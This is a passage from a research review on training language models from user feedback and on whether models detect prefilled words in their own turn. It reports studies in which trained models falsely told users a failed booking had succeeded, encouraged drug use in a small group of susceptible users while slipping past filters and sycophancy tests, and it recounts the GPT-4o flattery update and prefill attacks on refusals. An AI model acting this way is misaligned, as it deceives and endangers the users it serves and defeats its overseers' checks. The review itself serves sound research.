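On the first two tests, SFT made the model worse and the other training rule made it better, although both used the same log. SFT taught the model to write like the assistant in the log, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, which had often left users dissatisfied. The quality of those answers probably caused much of the damage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. To isolate it, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same log and change only the mask.

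The gains were smaller in the other models. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and improved slightly on the other tests, while two versions of Olmo 3 improved by about a point. With randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but lost 0.6 points on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best when a model can already make good use of feedback in its context. The method is limited because it only makes permanent the way a model already responds to feedback.

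Irrelevant messages had little effect on the training signal. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages. When the user instead asked for 27 times 4, the advantages for the email were close to zero. The researchers show 24 such cases, half of each kind and presumably chosen as clear examples, so the cases illustrate the effect more than they measure it.

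The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked concise and casual summaries, Qwen3-4B's summaries beat the untrained model's over 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preference, the model soon reversed its behaviour too. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in the same way, since the method doesn't distinguish good from malicious feedback.

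### When customers thank an agent that has failed

Feedback can also mislead a model when nobody intends it to. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models worked through 30 tasks a day with simulated users and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these experiments, some lasting a simulated year, and varied who the judge was.

Most runs used WebShop, an artificial online shop. When training used the true outcome to score attempts, a model with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 13 points out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it reached 55 after a week and then fell to 27 by day 14. In a year-long version, where the model judged itself but could also read the user's words, it fell back to its starting level in two weeks and never recovered.

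Kongsilp then used a separate model, with fixed weights, to judge each attempt from the user's reaction. Three of five runs with the second version of this judge collapsed after the first night. In one case the agent bought nothing, but the user still wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The judge gave this reaction the top score. One to three such thank-yous were enough to ruin a run, because the model had few other examples to learn from that night.

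A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 points on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although nearly all their training examples were still genuine successes. These runs had only about two examples a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline, since earlier runs with even fewer had held their gains over two weeks.

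The last experiment is the closest to real customer service. Agents handled airline, retail and phone-support requests on the τ²-bench benchmark, and the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right changes in the company's database. The judge identified their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days, training on customers' reactions had reduced the share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed from 23% to 4%. Training on verified successes also lowered its overall score, to 13%, so misplaced thanks explain only part of the fall. The difference between the two methods was clearest on airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after training on verified successes and 2% after training on customers' reactions.

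These models are small and their users were simulated, and nearly all they learned in WebShop was to finish a purchase rather than to choose better products. But even a larger model can't recover the true outcome from a customer's logged reaction if the customer didn't know it.

### Learning to target susceptible users

A model that learns to win approval from users who can't see the outcome may also learn to deceive them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users who gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on the rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle.

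In one setting, the model tried to book a flight with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

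Realistically, not every user would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some therapy users susceptible, using background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose that susceptible users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of responsible advice:

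| What the model does | Approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2% |
| Gives everyone responsible advice | 98% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 100% |

A model can gain the last two percentage points only if its answer depends on who is asking. Similarly, with the complaint about length, nearly all the benefit of a circuit linking the complaint to the reply came from a small part of the log. The effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the model could use other cues.

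Attempts to prevent the harmful behavior had mixed results. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using another model to filter out conversations it considered harmful before each round of training helped in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original therapy model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

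All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. The results show that this kind of training can produce a model that finds and exploits a small group of users, but they don't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harmful advice.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

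In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to shape its models, and that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second account, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, the company said that the update had added a reward signal based on those ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI added that the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

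Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account of the episode, reports that some of OpenAI's testers found the model slightly "off", but the company released the update after good results in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. The people who rated the model during training and the users in the A/B tests may have liked the same thing about it.

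This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, not a controlled experiment. As in the simulations, training rewarded users' immediate reactions. But OpenAI describes a general shift in the model's behaviour and does not suggest that the model had learned to target particular users.

### Imitating a log and optimising for approval

A model can pick up flattery from a log in two ways, and they lead to different amounts of it. Suppose that 2% of the answers in a log flatter the user, and that users approve of 80% of the flattering answers and 50% of the rest. A model trained to imitate the whole log will flatter about 2% of the time, however much users enjoyed it. If the developer keeps only the approved answers, flattery makes up

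$$\frac{0.02\times0.8}{0.02\times0.8+0.98\times0.5}\approx3.2\%$$

of the training data. The model still learns by imitation, but the selection has favoured one kind of answer. If the developer lets the new model talk to users and selects again, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of 1.6 each time. Flattery reaches about 18% after five rounds and 69% after ten. Training that directly maximises approval would push towards 100%, because flattery has the higher approval rate.

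Kongsilp's nightly training shows how selection can change what a model learns by imitation. The models learned mainly by predicting the tokens of accepted attempts, but the judge's errors determined which attempts were accepted. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, Llama behaved almost harmlessly in most of the settings before training, so the harmful advice it gave afterward was not simply copied from its earlier data. The exceptions were some conversations in which users asked whether to try something harmful, and political questions, on which the model already tended to agree with users and did so more after training. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear how much sycophancy in general comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already in the pretraining data.

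Looking inside the models could help separate these causes, but none of these studies did so. Kleine Buening and colleagues measured token probabilities. Kongsilp measured scores, as did Liu and colleagues. Williams and colleagues had their trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although nobody had trained them on such reasoning. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect what a model computes. A model that treats susceptible users differently must compute something that distinguishes them from other users, but its answers don't show whether it detects a few phrases or estimates more broadly what the user is like.

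### Training on the model's own conversations

When a company trains a new model on conversations with the old one, the old model's habits become part of the data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) analysed an early form of this problem, in which people publish a model's outputs and developers later collect them as training data.

In a hypothetical dataset, photographs show health workers who could equally well be doctors or nurses, and two thirds are labelled as nurses. A model that always picks the most probable label will call every new photograph a nurse. If its labels double the size of the dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%, and the next model will give that label an even higher probability. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities will leave the share at 67%. Similarly, if two thirds of the first answers in a support log are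 long, a model that always writes the most probable answer would make all its first answers long.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Suppose that each round adds $m$ new examples from people and $k$ from the current model, and that each model's outputs differ from its training data by at most $\delta$ on some measure of bias. Then

$$\text{total change in bias}\;\le\;\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

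for any number of rounds. If the model writes four fifths of the new examples, a bias of one percentage point per model can grow to at most five points.

In a test of this, GPT-2 completed sentences from the web and then trained on a growing mixture of human and model text. The number of quotation marks served as a rough measure of repetitive writing. With beam search, which looks for a highly probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per completion. With nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the likelier tokens, it rose from 0.4 to 0.6. The increase under beam search exceeded the limit, which was possible because beam search doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. The method for selecting a model's words in conversations with users can therefore affect the next model as much as the training method does.

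Later theory reaches similar conclusions about repeated retraining. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) summarises earlier results showing that quality declines without limit if each round's outputs replace the old data, but that the decline is bounded if they are added to it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues that repeated retraining picks out the factors in the data that don't depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is stronger. Real data may be less protective when several models learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses a model trained partly on natural data and partly on another model's output, and finds problems that the theory for single models doesn't capture.

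Users also change their behaviour in response to the model. Banihashem, Collina and colleagues study a simplified case in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, where the users and the AI want the same thing but the prompt shows only part of what a user intends. At each step, the developer retrains the model to do well on the data so far, without trying alternatives. The researchers prove that this process can always get stuck at a result worse than the best possible one, and that in some cases the model ends up worse than it began.

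Support logs could get stuck like this if customers learned that asking for a short answer made no difference. They would stop asking, and later logs would contain long answers and few complaints about them. A model trained on those logs would have little evidence that anyone wanted shorter answers.

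## Whether interaction logs explain how models check output against intention

Whether complaints in a log produce any particular circuit is an open question. One candidate for such a circuit is a check that some models seem to run on their own text. When a researcher inserts an odd word into a model's reply and then asks about it, the model often answers that the word was a mistake, and its answer depends partly on its activations from before the word appeared. One hypothesis is that models could have learned this check from logs full of customers writing "that's not what I meant", but there are at least three other plausible origins.

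### The prefill experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence and asked what word it brought to mind. He wrote the answer for them by prefilling the assistant's turn with a random word, such as "bread" for a sentence about a crooked painting. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied that it was an accident.

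A model could work this out by rereading the sentence and recomputing what it would have answered, or by using the prediction it made before the word appeared. Lindsey calls this earlier prediction the model's "intention", and the term has only that meaning here.

To test whether earlier activations mattered, Lindsey used concept injection, adding the vector for the prefilled word to the residual stream on the tokens of the sentence that came before the prefill. Claude Opus 4.1 then more often accepted the prefilled word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. In one example, the reason was so odd that the model retracted it. Lindsey did not count such answers as apologies, so some very half-hearted claims counted as acceptance.

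He repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and another Claude model judged whether each answer disowned the word. There were three controls:

- Injecting a random other word reduced apologies less than injecting the matching word, so the effect isn't just due to the disturbance.
- Injecting the matching word after the prefill, on the tokens of the follow-up question, had no similar effect.
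- Lindsey also measured how well the model could copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

In Opus 4.1, the effect peaked slightly past the middle layer. Injecting about two thirds of the way through the model was not effective here, although that depth worked best when the model had to detect an injected thought. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks.

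Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the largest falls in apologies, and many other Claude models had smaller ones. The smaller falls are weak evidence because Lindsey took each model's largest fall across all layers and five injection strengths, and the largest of many noisy comparisons can easily be above zero by chance.

The experiment shows that activations from before the prefill influence the answer, but it doesn't show exactly what information the model retrieves. The vector was applied to the tokens of the sentence, so the model may have used it to predict "bread" and later retrieved that prediction. Or it may have retrieved the altered sentence when the question was asked, and evaluated "bread" as a reasonable response to it.

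### Replacing the stored request in Llama

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found a similar check in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B without adding any concept vector. They paired open requests, such as "Think of a food", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis". Given an open request, the chat model had in effect settled on a topic before its first word. Across 50 sampled answers to each open request, it kept returning to the same few topics, while the pretrained model's answers varied much more.

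The researchers then told Llama to answer and afterwards report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. They prefilled the start of an answer about haggis after the open request, and did the same for other subjects. For the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

A transformer keeps the key and value vectors from earlier positions so that later tokens can attend to them. When G. and Lindsey replaced the vectors for the open request with those for the specific one, the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. Conversely, when Llama had chosen its own topic, swapping in a request about a different one made it falsely report a prefill. This happened in all eight subjects they tried, though not at every starting point for the swap.

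The swap worked even after Llama had finished its answer, so the model seems to make this comparison when it reports on a prefill rather than while it is writing.

G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the answer and a stored intention. However, the vectors they replaced also contain the user's request. After the swap, the stored request is in effect "Describe haggis", which an answer about haggis fits well. A model that only checked answers against requests would change its verdict in the same way. The result before the swap fits the researchers' reading better, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food" and Llama still flagged it. But Llama might have flagged haggis because it is an unusual choice, without having stored a choice of its own.

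The prompt can also affect whether a model uses its stored activations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept early in a conversation and removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only from its stored activations. By default, the injection barely changed the answers. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the model identified 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false positives.

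### Concordance heads

Lindsey suggests that the check in the prefill experiment might use *concordance heads*, attention heads that respond when two pieces of information fit together. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They asked the model whether a banana is yellow and traced its "yes" back to heads that attended from the word "yellow" to the word "banana". When they asked about a red banana, a different set of heads, the *discordance heads*, attended to "banana".

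In symbols, a head's score for an earlier position is

$$s=x_q^{\top}W\,x_k$$

Here $x_q$ is the stream at the current position (the query side), $x_k$ is the stream at the earlier position (the key side), and $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. For the concordance heads, yellow with banana raised the score and red with banana lowered it. The discordance heads did the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side, Haiku's answer changed from "yes" to "no". The same heads appeared to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

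In Lindsey's proposal, the query would represent the word in the assistant's turn, and the key would represent what the model had predicted before that word. If an injection adds $\alpha v_c$ to the key side, where $v_c$ is the vector for concept $c$ and $\alpha$ is the strength, the score becomes

$$x_q^{\top}W(x_k+\alpha v_c)=x_q^{\top}W\,x_k+\alpha\,x_q^{\top}W\,v_c.$$

If the written word and the injected concept are both "bread", the extra term should be positive, and the head should register a match. If the injected concept is unrelated, the extra term should be small. An injection after the prefill wouldn't change the earlier key. The proposal therefore fits the control results, but other circuits that compare a word with what came before it would fit them too.

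This circuit is a conjecture. Lindsey did not look for the heads in the prefill experiment, and Kamath and colleagues studied statements of fact in a different model. They found that Haiku seemed to test directly whether the two parts of a statement were compatible, with no clear sign that it first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the stated one. Heads of this kind could therefore detect that "bread" doesn't fit a sentence about a painting, without using any earlier prediction.

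### What each origin predicts

The check could come from users' corrections in logs, from ordinary prediction, from preference training, or from pressure to notice text that the model didn't write. These origins imply different things about which models should have it:

| Possible origin | Pretrained model, before later training | Model trained without corrective logs | Layer where the effect should peak |
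|---|---|---|---|
| Users' corrections | Has the check if its data contained enough corrections | Check is weak or missing | No clear prediction |
| Ordinary prediction | Has the check, but may not report it | Has the check | Deep enough for a prediction to have formed |
| Preference training | Lacks the check or can't use it | Has the check after preference training | Perhaps the same as for injected thoughts |
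| Pressure to notice inserted text | Lacks the check | Has the check if other training provided the pressure | No clear prediction |

The layer where the effect peaks is the least useful evidence about which kind of training produced it. A peak just past the middle is consistent with ordinary prediction, but any circuit that consults stored predictions, however it was trained, has to read them from layers where they exist. In Opus 4.1, the best layers for the two tasks differ, which is slight evidence against a single circuit from preference training that handles both.

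### Corrections from users

No experiment that traces the check to customer logs has come to light. There is also a problem with the idea itself, because a user's intent and a model's own earlier prediction are different things. In the router example, they can come apart in either direction:

| Text in the assistant's turn | Did the model expect to write it? | Did the customer want it? |
|---|---|---|
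| Nine paragraphs from the model | Yes | No |
| Three steps from the model | Yes | Yes |
| Three steps that someone inserted when the model was about to write nine paragraphs | No | Yes |
| The word "bread", which someone inserted | No | No |

Complaints depend on what the customer wanted, so a model should predict them by comparing the reply with the customer's wishes. Comparing the reply with the model's own predictions helps little. For example, if most first answers in a log are too long, the model will predict a long answer, even though customers complain about the length.

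Logs might still help indirectly. A support agent sometimes pastes in a reply meant for someone else, and the customer objects or the agent explains the mistake. The misplaced reply is unexpected and unwanted, so a model that tracks how unexpected a message is could better predict the objection or explanation. But people make the same mistake in forums and group chats, so a model could learn to track this without customer logs.

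### Ordinary prediction

Lindsey points out that any language model benefits from tracking how likely recent tokens were, because this indicates how predictable the rest of the text will be. The *surprise* of a token, $S$, is the model's loss on it. The *entropy*, $H$, is the average surprise of the next token under the model's predictions, and it is high when the model is uncertain.

G. and Lindsey measured how surprise affects Llama's uncertainty. They took a fixed text, added one more token that was more or less likely, and compared the entropy before ($H$) and after ($H'$). The change approximately followed a straight line:

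$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

A token that was more surprising than expected made the model less certain about the next one. The slope, $a$, was similar in the pretrained model and the chat model. The constant, $\beta$, was near zero for both on web text but strongly negative for the chat model in a chat, so the chat model became more certain there even after a token exactly as surprising as expected ($S=H$). Shifting the chat model's activations towards those for more surprising tokens raised its entropy.

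So a pretrained model already responds to surprising tokens, as this origin requires. But when a model explicitly reports a prefill, it seems to use a different mechanism. G. and Lindsey split the effect of their swap into a part within Llama's representations of surprise and entropy and a part outside them. The part outside reproduced the full effect, while the part inside left the verdict unchanged.

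Pretraining could also have produced a separate circuit for comparing words with predictions. Testing pretrained models would help, but neither paper includes the explicit prefill test on one. Lindsey asked some pretrained Claude models to detect injected thoughts, and none had more correct detections than false alarms. Even if pretrained models also failed the prefill test, they might still make the comparison but be unable to use it to answer a question.

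### Preference training

The best evidence for preference training comes from the controlled runs in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, where DPO succeeded and SFT failed. But those runs measured whether models could detect injected concepts, and nobody has reported giving the same models the prefill test.

G. and Lindsey studied a related ability, which they call implicit self-recognition. Chat models are more certain when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. The researchers measured this in OLMo-3-32B after each stage of training. The pretrained model had essentially no such ability. It appeared after SFT, but only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to the user's turn and to text without chat formatting, and reinforcement learning increased it further.

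SFT was therefore enough to start implicit recognition, though the stages also differ in their data. G. and Lindsey don't know how the effect arises. They suggest that later training makes a model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its own text contains fewer surprising tokens, which makes it more confident still. This result is limited evidence about the explicit check, which used a different mechanism in Llama.

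### Noticing inserted text

People sometimes try to get past an assistant's refusals by prefilling its turn with the start of an answer to a harmful request. Lindsey notes that developers train Claude models to resist this, and such training would reward a model for distinguishing its own words from inserted ones. Pretraining doesn't reward this, because the model wrote almost none of the text it learns from.

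If this training were the main cause, we might expect models to notice prefills fairly reliably. In *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues found that this ability was inconsistent across models and datasets, and that models rarely mentioned tampering unless asked. A later paper, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), tested models on inserted text that contradicted their usual preferences. Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the test, with no false positives.

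Low detection rates don't rule this origin out. A developer may train a model to abandon a harmful answer without training it to report who started the answer, and the model could learn to stop by recognising harmful text, whoever wrote it. It is also unclear whether Llama had any training against prefills. To test for this origin, researchers would need to compare two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included inserted text.

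### Why sceptics doubt that this is introspection

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state. The model must not have inferred the description just by reading its own output. It must also represent the state *as* its own before reporting it. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments don't show this last condition directly.

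A sceptic can accept all the measurements and still deny that the last condition holds. People often type something odd and then disown it ("Sorry, wrong window"). To predict these apologies, a model has to detect when a message doesn't fit the conversation and raise the probability that an apology follows. The most efficient way to detect the mismatch may be to reuse expectations the model has already computed. Injecting the vector for bread makes "bread" seem to fit, so an apology becomes less likely. The model never has to represent those expectations as its own.

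The way Lindsey made the vectors supports this reading. He recorded them just before a model was about to talk about a concept, so they may encode both the concept and which word is likely to come next. Lindsey thinks this makes them good stand-ins for an intention, while a sceptic would say that the injection changes what seems likely in the text and the model's answer changes accordingly.

Researchers could test the sceptical account by inserting the odd word, such as "bread", into a user's message or a character's dialogue, injecting the matching concept beforehand, and asking the model whether the speaker had meant to say it. If the injection had the same effect there as in the assistant's turn, the check would probably be a general one for text that doesn't fit. If it worked only in the assistant's turn, the sceptic would have to explain the difference. Lindsey lists as an open question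 whether models tie internal states to the assistant in particular.

Lindsey's claims are modest, which narrows the disagreement. He thinks the simplest explanation is a collection of separate circuits, each with a narrow purpose, some of which may have developed for tasks unrelated to introspection.

### Self-prediction from ordinary fine-tuning

*Me, Myself, and π* offers a more ordinary explanation for some apparent introspection. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can produce introspective abilities without explicit training in introspection. They base this on the experiment in which Qwen3-8B learned to predict the opening words of its own answers.

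If that is right, a model may need neither corrective logs nor preference pairs to learn facts about its own output. But the model could have passed this test without examining itself. Fine-tuning had linked each of 500 questions to a randomly assigned word, and asking the model how it would answer one of them could have triggered the same link. The researchers also restricted the output to the 50 possible words. Predicting a word before writing it also differs from judging afterwards whether a word was intended.

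### A test with matched logs

To find out whether logs produce the check, researchers could train three models with the same architecture, starting weights and data, apart from one set of support logs:

| Version of the logs | What happens to each correction and the reply after it |
|---|---|
| Kept | Both stay in place |
| Deleted | Ordinary conversation of the same length replaces them |
| Shuffled | Both move to a different conversation about a similar problem |

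The shuffled logs would contain the same complaints with the same replies, and would lack only the link between each complaint and the output that caused it.

After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, identical for all three and free of corrections, each model would take the prefill test. A useful measure is

$$E=A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{matching}}$$

where $A$ is the share of trials in which the model disowns the prefilled word, after the injection of either a random concept or the matching one. Researchers should also ask each model about words it really did choose. A model trained on many complaints may learn to apologise for everything, which would look like successful detection if every word in the test were a prefill. All three conditions that Lindsey used to measure apologies had this limitation.

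If models learn the check from users' corrections, $E$ should be clearly higher with the kept logs than with the shuffled or deleted logs. If the kept and shuffled logs give similar results, and $E$ is higher with both than with the deleted logs, the wording of corrections is probably what helps, perhaps because the model learns from it how to answer the question. If all three models have the same clearly positive $E$, the logs are unnecessary and ordinary prediction becomes the leading explanation. If $E$ is near zero in all three, the researchers could give some copies preference training and train others on conversations with inserted text, to see which raises $E$.

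The rest of the training data would have to be free of corrections too, since forum threads contain many of them. Otherwise the experiment could show only whether customer logs have an effect beyond that of the other text. The researchers would also need to test the models at several points in training, to rule out the possibility of only a delay, like the one seen with induction heads.

Model size may be the greatest obstacle. G. and Lindsey found almost no implicit self-recognition in models of about 2 billion parameters and the most at about 70 billion. If the explicit check also needs a large model, running this experiment with small models could fail to find the check in any of the three and leave the question open. The researchers should therefore first confirm that an ordinary chat model of the same size passes the prefill test.
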